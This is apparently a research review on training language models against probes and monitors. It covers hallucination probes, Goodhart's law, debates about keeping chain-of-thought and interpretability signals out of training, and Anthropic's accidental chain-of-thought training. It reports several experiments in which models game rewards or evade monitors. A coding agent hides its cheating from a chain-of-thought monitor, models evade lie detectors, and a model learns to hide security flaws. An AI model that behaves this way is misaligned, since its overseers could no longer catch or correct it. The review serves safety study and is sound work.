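Prasad and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on factual errors. They had Gemma-3-12B-IT write long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. The answers contained an average of 65 checkable claims each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked nearly 5 million of these claims with web search. It found support for 65% and judged 23% unsupported, which the researchers count as hallucinations. It didn't have enough information to judge the rest.

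They then fitted four probes to the original model's activations, using Gemini's labels:

| Probe | What it predicts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Whether two neighboring tokens belong to the same claim | Monitoring |
| Classification | Whether the claim is a hallucination | Monitoring |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the claim | Reward |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right claim | Reward |

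When the classification probe gives a claim at least a 70% chance of being a hallucination, the model gets a separate prompt about that claim. The model then writes a short passage maintaining, correcting or retracting the claim. In training, it writes 32 passages per claim.

The reward for a correction is the correction probe's estimate of its probability of success, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions are easier, so Prasad and colleagues scale the reward for them down to at most 0.65. They also adjust this reward during training to keep about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Copies of the original model check the wording of each passage. An unreadable passage gets −0.2, and one that is vague or ends up maintaining the claim gets 0. Training then subtracts the group's average reward from each passage's reward, as in the policy gradient above.

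All four probes run on the frozen original model during training. This cost about $3,800 for the first 300 steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini grade every passage. In an earlier version, Prasad and colleagues used the model's own written ratings as the reward instead of the probes. The trained model hallucinated more, which they attribute to the ratings not separating good passages from bad ones well.

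### Where the 58% reduction came from

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Prasad and colleagues divide this reduction into three parts, and the table shows approximate counts from their detailed results.

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, answers left as written | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with passages inserted into its answers | 9.6 | 35 points |
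| After counting the claims those passages fixed | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the 10 points reflect a change in how the model answers by itself. The 35 points come from inserting each correction or retraction into the answer and letting the model continue. With its own correction in the text, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The 13 points are the hallucinations that were corrected or retracted, minus the true claims that the corrections and retractions spoiled.

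Monitoring and insertion alone achieve much of the 58% reduction. The original model had about 31% fewer hallucinations with the same monitoring probes and inserted passages than without them. The 58% also depends slightly on extra sampling. The trained model writes 32 passages for each flagged claim, and the reward probe is used to select the best passage among those with the most common action. With a single passage per claim, the reduction was about 57%.

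One clear side effect of training was that the model never kept a true claim when the monitoring probes wrongly flagged it, whereas the original model kept about 37% of such claims. These false alarms occurred roughly once per answer. However, the original model's decisions to keep claims weren't a useful check on the probes, because it had also maintained 39% of the hallucinations that Prasad and colleagues asked it about when they collected data for the probes.

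### Did the probes still work on the trained model?

Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes could run on the trained model, which would save a developer from running the original model alongside it. They had the probes choose among the same 32 passages using activations from either model:

| Activations from | Caught hallucinations corrected | Caught hallucinations retracted |
|---|---|---|
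| Trained model | 22.9% | 32.4% |
| Original model | 22.7% | 32.7% |

The reward probes choose passages of equal quality from either model's activations, so the training doesn't seem to have changed what they measure. But this test can't show that they still separate good passages from bad ones, because they could be choosing equally badly from both models' activations.

The benefit of choosing among many passages shrank after training. On the original model, choosing from 32 passages instead of writing one raised the share of caught hallucinations that were corrected or retracted from 17% to 31%. On the trained model, the share rose only from 52% to 55%. This could be harmless, because the trained model's passages may be more alike, which leaves less to choose from, and the vote on the action also changes the mix of corrections and retractions. However, the benefit would also shrink if the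 remaining bad passages were the ones the probes overrate. The reward probes' AUROC on the trained model's passages would help settle this, but Prasad and colleagues don't report it.

The monitoring probes were less likely to become unreliable, because they only selected the claims used for training, and the model was never rewarded for lowering their scores. On the trained model's unaltered answers, 88% of the claims the probes flagged were hallucinations (precision), and the probes caught 61% of all hallucinations (recall).

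These figures aren't one half of a clean before-and-after comparison. The classification probe's AUROC of 0.94 comes from an easier test, in which it ran on the original model's activations and Gemini marked where each claim began and ended. The detailed results do allow a rough comparison of recall at the same threshold, with each model writing its own answers and one passage per flagged claim:

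| Answers | Recall, original model | Recall, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Left as written | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| With passages inserted | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The drop from 0.62 to 0.56 could have occurred even if training didn't damage the probes, because the text changed too. The hallucinations that remain after several corrections may be ones about which the model has little internal doubt. There is a hint of the same effect in the answers left as written. After training, the number of hallucinations that the probes caught in those answers fell by 12%, while the number they missed fell by only 7%. The model improved more on errors that the probes could detect, so the probes missed a slightly larger share of the errors that remained.

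A model could also reduce its hallucinations by claiming less, but Prasad and colleagues found that the number of claims per answer barely changed, from 63.6 before training to 63.4 after. In a blind comparison of accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer on 508 of 999 questions, so the model did not simply become vague.

Gemini both supplied the probes' labels and graded the final results, so the evaluation can't detect Gemini's own mistakes. Prasad and colleagues manually audited some of the labels, which reduces this concern. They conclude that, in this case, learning the intended behavior was easier for the model than fooling the probes, and that this could change with more training.

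### Preference training and penalties in the toxicity study

Wehner and Fritz tested both preference training and a loss penalty on Gemma-3-1B, a model with no safety training. They wanted to make its replies to toxic online comments less toxic. Toxicity is not an uncertainty signal, but it is convenient for studying how training affects probes because an existing text classifier can label it easily. Each probe was a linear classifier fitted to 500 of the model's replies.

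For preference training, the model wrote five replies to each comment, and Wehner and Fritz used the ones with the lowest and highest probe scores as the preferred and rejected replies in the DPO loss:

−ln σ(β[ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ is the rejected one, and π and π₀ are the probabilities under the trained and original models. The probe's score isn't in this formula, so no gradient passes through the probe. For comparison, they trained a model on pairs chosen by the text classifier.

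The supervised runs fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments, with or without the penalty λ·s. This setup represents a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered text without copying its tone.

After each run, they measured the AUROC of three kinds of probe. The training probes supplied the scores used in the probe-based runs. The held-out probes come from separate data, and no run trained on them. The refitted probes were fitted from scratch to the trained model's activations.

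| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

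Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic. All three preference runs lowered this rate, and the probes remained accurate after the runs that used them. Surprisingly, held-out probes did worst after the run that used no probe. Their AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.994 after preference training with ten probes.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training with probes encourages the model to keep the features that the probes measure, since those features distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. This explanation is incomplete, because the model is trained only on pairs of texts in both cases. Perhaps pairs chosen by a probe differ more clearly in whatever the probe measures, so that learning to prefer one reply strengthens those features, but the study doesn't test this.

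The difference could also be partly chance. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with only one random seed and describe the results as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 replies, so the gap between 11% and 15% is four replies. If the AUROC figures are based on similarly few toxic replies, the 0.866 has a standard error of about 0.07, which puts it less than two standard errors below 0.994.

The refitted probes' 0.770 in the classifier run understates how much information a linear probe can use in the model's activations, since held-out probes reached 0.866 on the same model. The refitted probes probably had too few toxic examples to find that information, because 500 replies from a model with an 11% toxicity rate contain only about 55 toxic ones.

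The supervised runs are a weak test of how a penalty affects a probe, because the penalty hardly changed the model's behavior. With one training probe, it lowered the toxicity rate from 38% to 35%, still well above the model's starting rate. In separate trials with ten probes used in turn, the rate was 37% at λ = 1 and 34% at λ = 1,000. The training probe's AUROC fell only slightly in the one-probe runs, from 0.974 to 0.942, but a penalty that changed the behavior more might also have damaged the probes more.

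### What a refitted probe shows

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested loss penalties on harmful and dishonest text in larger models. In this and other experiments, models learned to lower a probe's score while keeping the behavior the probe was supposed to detect. In the same study, however, behavior improved when the researchers kept updating the probe on the model's current activations throughout training. Qwen3-14B's score on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several at once.

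The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the models they had trained with updated probes. The new probes detected harmful text with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models, and dishonest text with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. So even training with a gradient through the probe did not remove the information from the activations.

A refitted probe can score well even when the training didn't work, though. For Llama 3 8B, a refitted linear probe reached 0.90 both after training with an updated probe, which made the model less harmful, and after training with a fixed probe, which left it largely unchanged. A good refitted probe also doesn't show that a deployed monitor will work, because a deployed monitor usually has the old weights and cutoff.

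*Honesty Is a Race* gives a clear example of a probe that fails only at its old cutoff. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles that ask whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The model received a fixed reward for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof, and in some runs it learned to give that answer to nearly every puzzle. Training used no probe, but Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted one beforehand to tell derivable goals from underivable ones.

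In the runs where the model started bluffing, the old probe and cutoff classified 55% to 98% of the underivable goals as derivable. But the probe's scores for derivable and underivable goals remained well separated, so it needed only a new cutoff. In the runs where the model stayed honest or became honest again, the old cutoff was still 91% to 99.6% accurate.

An error probe can also keep ranking answers correctly after training while a fixed cutoff stops working. Suppose that before training, wrong answers score between 0.6 and 0.9 and right answers between 0.1 and 0.4. After training, wrong answers score between 0.3 and 0.45 and right answers between 0.05 and 0.2. AUROC is 1 in both cases, but a cutoff of 0.5 catches every error before training and none afterwards. Wehner and Fritz think something similar happened in their supervised runs, where all the scores fell but mostly stayed in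 the same order.

A developer with labelled answers from the trained model can therefore measure the old probe's performance at its old cutoff, the old probe's AUROC, and the AUROC of a refitted probe.

| Old cutoff | Old probe's AUROC | Refitted probe's AUROC | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | High | High | The old monitor still works |
| Fails | High | High | The scores have shifted, and a new cutoff is enough |
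| Fails | Low | High | The information is there, but the old probe misses it |
| Fails | Low | Low | The information is gone, or the new probe had too few labels or too simple a form to find it |

Reinforcement learning can apparently also stop a probe from working well until it is refitted. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 study by Nabi in which a refitted probe stayed accurate after GRPO training, but its direction in the activations had rotated.

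Refitted probes, like other probes, can do much worse on unfamiliar text. In the study of harmful and dishonest text, the scores of 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty came from examples in which a model had been told to lie, the same kind the researchers used to fit the probe. On the MASK examples, refitted probes scored only 0.72 and 0.69. The original model's probe scored 0.73 there, so training caused little of that weakness.

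Results on toxicity and harmfulness may also overstate how well a new probe would detect factual errors after training. A reply's toxicity is mostly visible in its wording, so any model that understands the reply probably encodes its toxicity, and a new probe can find it. The wording of "The town was founded in 1842" doesn't reveal whether the date is right. A probe can detect a wrong date only if the model has encoded something about the true date or about its own uncertainty, and training could erase that information without making the model worse at understanding text. Prasad and colleagues had the labels to test for this but reported no refitted probes, so the best evidence that training preserves information about factual errors is still how well their old probes worked on the trained model.

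## Should some signals be kept out of training?

Some probes kept working after developers trained models on their scores, while others needed a new cutoff or new weights. Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself also made it agree with itself on wrong answers. A cautious developer could therefore leave some signals out of training and use them only to test the finished model. Most of the arguments about whether to do this come from AI safety researchers, who worry more about models hiding goals their developers didn't intend than about factual errors such as wrong dates.

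### Goodhart's law

*Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that patterns in data tend to break down when people start using them for control. This can happen when a developer trains a model on a measurable sign of what they want, such as low entropy as a sign of a right answer. Even if the original model's low-entropy answers are usually right, training that makes low entropy more common also changes the distribution of answers, and low-entropy answers from the new distribution need not usually be right.

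For example, suppose a model is right 70% of the time overall and 90% of the time when entropy is low. If training gives every answer low entropy but teaches the model nothing, low-entropy answers will be right only 70% of the time, so P(A | B) falls to the base rate, P(A). Training on a signal doesn't always have this effect. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a correlation between a measure and a goal on a reference distribution doesn't show that maximizing the measure maximizes the goal, but that doesn't mean every measure becomes harmful when maximized.

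*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes four ways this can happen, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. The examples here apply them to uncertainty signals:

- Regressional: the measure contains some error, so the best scores are partly luck. The lowest-entropy answer among many may have low entropy by chance.
- Extremal: the relationship holds only in the usual range. A rise in agreement from 50% to 80% may be informative, but not once training has pushed every question close to 100%.
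- Causal: the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing one doesn't change the other. A model may write more fluently about subjects it knows, but making it write fluently won't teach it new subjects.
- Adversarial: someone, possibly the model, deliberately games the measure.

### Yudkowsky's and Mowshowitz's warnings

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to detectors of "unaligned thoughts". He argues that training against such a detector partly improves the model's thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect. The essay doesn't estimate how large each effect is, and much of the later disagreement is about their size.

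*The Most Forbidden Technique* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2025) states the warning as a rule. If developers use a technique to examine how a model produces its output, they should train only on the output, because they need the technique to find out when the model misbehaves.

Mowshowitz's main evidence is an OpenAI experiment with a coding agent and a monitor that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The agent became more capable and cheated no more than before after a little training against the monitor, but with more training it kept cheating and stopped writing about it.

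Mowshowitz also worries about indirect pressure. If developers fix only the problems a monitor finds, they may be left with a model whose problems the monitor misses. The OpenAI researchers raised this possibility too, though they had found no evidence of it.

Applied literally, the rule is a poor guide to uncertainty signals. It would allow training on agreement and stated confidence because both come from the model's output, even though rewarding agreement can make it useless for finding errors. The reason behind the rule is more useful than the distinction between outputs and internals. A developer who trains on any signal should expect to trust it less as a check afterwards, unless new evidence shows it still works.

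### Selecting a model or training it to pass

Matt MacDermott (2025) argues that using a detector to test models is very different from training against it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) recounts the example of a developer with a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and fails 90% of the misaligned ones.

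Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. If the developer picks ideas at random and discards every model that fails, the first model to pass has a 90/180, or 50%, chance of being aligned. This takes an average of 5.6 attempts, since 18% of the models pass.

The developer could instead change the training loss to penalize failing the test. MacDermott assumes the test is easy to fool, in the sense that every misaligned model that fails has nearly the same weights as a misaligned model that passes. Training might then make small changes that let all 1,000 models pass, with only the original 100 aligned, so the chance of success would still be 10%.

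The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, given the assumptions. MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% is a judgement about what training will do. Nearby weights that fool the test make this outcome plausible, but training may find a real improvement first.

Suppose training makes all the models pass, but fixes only a fraction f of the 810 misaligned models that would have failed and disguises the rest. There are then 100 + 810f aligned models. Training does as well as selection if this number reaches 500, which requires f to be about 0.49. The penalty therefore has to fix about half of the models that would have failed, which would make Yudkowsky's two "parts" roughly equal in size.

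Selection helps much less if good models are rare and the test is weak. In MacDermott's harder case, only 1% of models are aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass as the others. Passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or a probability of about 2%. Passing five such tests would multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability to 24% if the tests' errors were independent. But five measures computed from the same ten sampled answers would add much less, because they would mostly be wrong about the same models.

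### Selection can also fail

Choosing among finished answers or models doesn't fully avoid Goodhart's law. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a probe gives every right answer a score of 0.8. It gives 99% of wrong answers a score of 0.2 and the other 1% a score of 0.99. The probe looks excellent, with an AUROC of 0.99. If the developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer is right when at least one sample is right and no wrong sample scores 0.99. The probability of this is 0.995ⁿ − 0.495ⁿ.

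| Samples | Chance that the highest-scoring answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 96% |
| 64 | 73% |
| 256 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

A little selection works very well here, but a lot almost guarantees a wrong answer. The result depends on how common large errors in the score are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the problem is mild. If extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme differences in the goal, the correlation between the measure and the goal becomes negative among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a case in between, where further selection stops helping but does no harm. A test on ordinary answers may contain too few extreme errors to show which case applies.

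### When training on the test is the better choice

Training on a test can be worthwhile even if it ruins the test, because it may also produce more good models. Bayes' rule in odds form separates the two effects:

odds of aligned after passing = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds of aligned before the test.

The ratio in brackets measures how informative the test is. Training on the test will probably lower this ratio, but it may also raise the odds it multiplies. The table compares MacDermott's selection case with two invented outcomes of training on the test. In both invented outcomes, training weakens the test so that 80% of misaligned models pass.

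| | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test kept out of training | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Trained on, small improvement | 30% | 96% | 80% | 34% |
| Trained on, large improvement | 60% | 96% | 80% | 64% |

In the second row, the odds before the test are 3:7 and the ratio is 1.2, which gives odds of 0.51. Keeping the test out of training would have been better. In the third row, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.8, so training on the test is better even though the test has become nearly useless.

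The developer's budget also matters. A developer who can afford only one model, and will deploy it whether or not it passes, gets an aligned model 10% of the time in the first row, 30% in the second and 60% in the third. Training on the test is the better choice in both cases, because selection helps only a developer who is willing to discard models that fail.

A held-out test can also show which training ideas work. With the test kept out of training, the pass rate is 10% plus 0.8 times the share of aligned models, so an idea whose models pass 50% of the time is producing five times as many aligned models as one whose models pass 18% of the time. Between the other two rows, the share of aligned models doubles from 30% to 60%, but the pass rate rises only from 85% to 90%, so a developer might well be in the third row and be unable to tell.

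### Repeated attempts may fail for the same reason

MacDermott's 50% depends on each attempt having an independent 10% chance of success. Real attempts tend to share researchers, data, model designs and mistakes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the problem is easy and half the training ideas work, and an 80% chance that it is hard and none do. On average, 10% of ideas still work.

If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer keeps trying until some model passes, the chance is only 18%. When the problem is easy, 90% of passing models are aligned, but when it is hard, a misaligned model eventually passes. Each failure is evidence that the problem is hard, so a model that passes on the sixth attempt has less than a 6% chance of being aligned. Limiting the number of attempts would help, as would changing the approach after repeated failures.

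Developers also usually adjust the training based on test results rather than picking the next idea at random, and MacDermott concedes that this makes validation more like optimization. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares the process to natural selection. If developers repeatedly remove the bad behavior they can detect while training keeps producing more of it, the behavior that survives will be the kind they can't detect. The essay proposes evaluating the model as it was before any training on interpretability tools. A similar precaution for uncertainty signals would be to keep the original model and record its answers and scores, though these provide little information about errors that only the new model makes.

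### Nanda's case for using internals

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks researchers should study training on model internals before deciding whether to forbid it. Some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, are hard to specify from outputs alone. Nanda also points out that all alignment training optimizes some imperfect measure of good behavior. Most developers accept this for outputs, so a ban on training on internals would need evidence that internals are more fragile.

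Nanda expects training to favor whichever solution is easiest to learn. If a model can do well on a task only by defeating the probe, the probe must be very robust. If there is also an easy honest solution, the probe only has to be robust enough that defeating it is harder than being honest. This would explain some of the differences between experiments. A model can often withdraw a doubtful claim easily, as in *Features as Rewards*, but it can't easily learn thousands of obscure dates from a reward that doesn't supply them.

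*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts Bronson Schoen's objection that the main issue is having a held-out detector. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check the model's internals. A developer who trains on the internals may have nothing left to check. Schoen also expects companies to use a profitable technique until someone proves that it hides problems, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

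Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, which may not all fail together. Nonlinear probes might still work if linear ones stop working, and a probe for one concept might still work after training on another. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to be an important test. That doubt weakens the case for protecting today's probes, but a developer who already relies on one to catch errors still has a reason to protect it.

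A developer who trains against a fixed probe can probably fit another one afterwards, but Nanda worries that repeatedly refitting the probe during training might teach the model to represent information in a way no probe can read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gives some evidence against this, since newly fitted probes worked well on models trained with probes that were updated during training. But that study covered harmful and dishonest text, and longer training might have a different effect.

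### Byrnes's condition

Steven Byrnes (2026, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*) agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about ordinary language models but describes a design that might avoid the most obvious failure. Human compassion inspired the design. People can feel bad just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must turn a belief into a reward.

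Byrnes argues that this works because prediction errors correct the brain's beliefs, while rewards change what a person wants, so a reward doesn't directly reshape the beliefs that produced it. A language model has no such separation. Training it on a reward can change any of its weights, including those that produce the activations a probe reads.

Byrnes later corrected the argument. Suppose a system has one deceptive plan that sets off a detector and another that doesn't. Even if the reward can't alter the system's beliefs, it will reinforce the undetected plan whenever the system tries it. The separation removes the direct pressure to create such a plan, but training can still select one that already exists.

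The same limit applies to probes on a frozen copy of a language model, since the reward can still favor text that the probe overrates. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* argues that this can happen even if such text is rare at first. If one response in 10,000 is a lie that the probe misses, a training run with a million responses will contain about 100 such lies. Whether training makes them common depends on how much more reward they get than honest answers and how long the run lasts.

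### Dividing signals between training and testing

By July 2026, some researchers had proposed a compromise in which developers train on some imperfect measures of good behavior, including internal ones, but keep others out of training for use in tests. The test measures should not be correlated with the training measures. "Correlated" can mean that two measures miss the same problems or that training on one also damages the other, so developers have to check for both.

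Suppose two signals each miss 20% of a model's errors before training, and training on the first leaves only the errors that it misses. If the two signals' misses are independent, the second should still catch 80% of the remaining errors, so only 4% of the original errors would go undetected. But if both signals miss the same errors, the second will catch none of the remaining ones. Training would then appear to have removed every error, even though the developer never trained on the second signal.

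By this standard, semantic entropy is a poor test of a model trained for agreement, because entropy and agreement both depend on the same sampled answers and miss errors that the model repeats every time. A probe is a better candidate, since probes caught many repeated errors in models that had not been trained this way. Stated confidence is less promising if the developer taught the model to report its agreement. Cross-prompt disagreement falls in between, because rewording the prompt exposes some repeated errors but not all.

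Holding signals back also has a downside, because training on more of them may do more to prevent bad behavior. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to hide security flaws in code. The model learned to use its reasoning to evade a monitor that read the code or one that read the reasoning, but not both at once. A developer who trains on both monitors may get a better model, but then needs a third way to test it.

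The same essay describes an experiment with lie detectors by the research organization FAR. When reinforcement learning used a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. With detectors that caught more than about 80%, the models lied less than 25% of the time. Keeping the model close to an honest starting point, or using preference training instead, also helped. These choices seem to raise f, the fraction of failures in the earlier calculation that training fixes instead of hiding.

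The most accurate signal is the safest one to train on, but it is also the one a developer would most like to keep for testing. A reasonable way to divide signals between training and testing depends on whether another accurate signal is available that misses different errors.

### Do these arguments apply to honest mistakes?

A model that gives the wrong founding date isn't necessarily hiding the right one. It may have no incentive to defeat a probe and no ability to do so deliberately. That rules out adversarial Goodhart in most cases, but the other three mechanisms don't require intent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considered its models too weak to game a reward strategically, but found that training too hard on the reward still made the results worse.

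In their Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles that require combining three or four numbers to reach a target. A probe on the trained model separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.98. When they sampled 16 solutions for each puzzle and kept the one the probe scored highest, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%.

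They then used the same probe's score as the reward. Over 100 training steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. Training used the score only as a reward, so the failure didn't require a gradient through the probe. The damage was small for about the first 30 steps, so a developer who stopped there might have thought the probe was safe to train on.

The probe had apparently learned to associate orderly reasoning with right solutions. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, every response eventually contained at least three stock features such as "let me" or numbered steps, compared with 15% of responses after ordinary training. In one response, the model wrote that it would work "step by step" towards 62 from the numbers 97, 11 and 46, then gave (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137. The correlation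 between these features and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03. This is an example of causal Goodhart, because the orderly style had accompanied right answers without producing them.

The experiment also supports MacDermott's distinction between selection and training, since the same probe raised accuracy by 12 points when used for selection and lowered it by 25 when used for training. However, Yeung and Ramaswamy trained on the probe's score with only one small model and one kind of puzzle, and they selected among only 16 solutions. Selecting among many more might also have favored solutions that the probe badly misjudged.

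Some parts of the safety argument are weaker for uncertainty signals. Developers can often check whether an answer is right, so they can measure whether training fixed errors or only changed the scores those errors receive. They have no comparable way to check a model's hidden goals. If a probe for factual errors stops working, developers can detect the failure with labelled answers, which may be enough to fit a new probe. Being mistaken also doesn't lead a model to evade the signals that developers keep out of training, though training could still damage those signals by accident.

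Whether to keep a signal out of training also depends on what the reward encourages. Rewarding low uncertainty encourages the model to look certain whether or not it is right, while a proper scoring rule with accurate labels rewards honest confidence. Before training with such a rule, stated confidence was often little better than guessing, so keeping it out of training would preserve almost nothing useful. There is a much stronger case for holding back a signal that already detects errors well when the reward would push it toward a fixed value.

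A developer who has an answer key may also be able to limit how far a model can exploit a signal. Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by a correctness score of 1 for a right solution and at most 0.1 for a wrong one, so a wrong solution received little reward even with a perfect probe score. The collapse did not occur. Accuracy on the model's first answer was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% after training on correctness alone, though the difference was not statistically significant when they counted one response per problem.

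## Do signals left out of training stay valid, and how can that be checked?

Keeping a signal out of the reward stops training from directly rewarding the model for gaming it, but the signal can still change. Training alters the weights that produce every token probability, sampled answer and activation, rewarded or not. A developer who reserves a signal for testing therefore also has to check that the signal is still valid after training.

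### How unused signals drift

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is an early example. According to Müller and colleagues, it documented worse calibration after instruction tuning but didn't analyze how the confidence scores had shifted. They extended the test to newer open models, which answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and used the probability of that letter as the confidence.

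Müller and colleagues found that the probabilities of many instruction-tuned models collapse onto one option, while reasoning models differ by provider. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settle on an option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities collapse in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 consider several options as they reason, and they mostly kept or improved on the calibration of the base models. Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the difference, but they couldn't see how the companies had trained the models. Instruction-tuned models have often had preference training too, so comparing them with base models can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training.

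In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models themselves, which makes the cause clearer. They used ordinary instruction data and tested the models on the same multiple-choice questions in 42 languages. The table shows the results for one of their training datasets. Entropy is over the four answer options and appears to be in bits, so the maximum is 2.

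| Model | Version | Accuracy | Entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Base | 32.6% | 1.79 | 0.051 |
| | Tuned | 37.2% | 0.95 | 0.317 |
| | Tuned with label smoothing | 37.0% | 1.67 | 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 35.4% | 1.86 | 0.041 |
| | Tuned | 37.2% | 1.56 | 0.053 |
| | Tuned with label smoothing | 37.4% | 1.70 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 43.1% | 1.59 | 0.023 |
| | Tuned | 43.9% | 1.35 | 0.071 |
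| | Tuned with label smoothing | 43.8% | 1.52 | 0.032 |

Fine-tuning raises the probability of one target answer, and the added confidence extended to questions the models hadn't trained on, although confidence itself was never rewarded. Confidence rose even in Yoruba, which wasn't in the tuning data, but accuracy there didn't.

The effect varies a lot. Gemma's ECE rose sixfold, while Mistral's hardly changed and, on a harder set of questions, fell from 0.150 to 0.132. The base models' good calibration is also less impressive than it looks, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, and a model that is right a third of the time can be well calibrated by spreading its probability almost evenly. Huang and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it's unclear whether the tuned models still rank their answers as well as before.

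Label smoothing moves a small share of the target probability, here 10%, from the correct token to all tokens equally. It repaired most of the damage with almost no loss of accuracy. But it works by training the model to keep its entropy up, so entropy is no longer a held-out signal.

A developer can't assume that an unused signal will get worse or that it will stay the same, because reinforcement learning for correctness alone can move two unused signals in opposite directions. In the RLCR experiments, it inflated stated confidence and left it no better than guessing. Semantic entropy, which measures the spread of sampled answers, held up better in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. Correctness-only training made it a better error signal on HotpotQA for Llama and changed it little there for the other two models, but made it slightly worse on the other question sets for all three.

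### Written reasoning as a held-out signal

The chain of thought is the best-documented case of trying to keep a signal out of training. Monitors mostly check it for misbehavior rather than uncertainty, but the problem is the same, because rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good could make the reasoning useless as evidence.

In its January 2026 *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, advises developers, "all else equal", not to train chains of thought to "look nice". It does not recommend that companies publish them, because outside pressure could lead companies to tidy them up. The advice has a large exception, because the Forum accepts that rewarding good reasoning steps might make models safer by enough to justify the loss of monitorability.

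Companies have found it hard to follow even their own rules. In an April 2026 risk update for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved using a computer's graphical interface, doing office work, and solving a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was unsure how much the model's reasoning had changed, but thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

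Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases: an error in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, and a case with Opus 4 in which Anthropic apparently hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid such training. It also happened again later. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes estimates that Anthropic published in August and calls them lower bounds.

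Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, suggested that reading 100 random reward inputs would probably have exposed the 8% error. The last column applies that idea to the August estimates, assuming that the samples are independent and that the reader recognizes a leak.

| Model | Episodes with leaked reasoning | Chance that 100 samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
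| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
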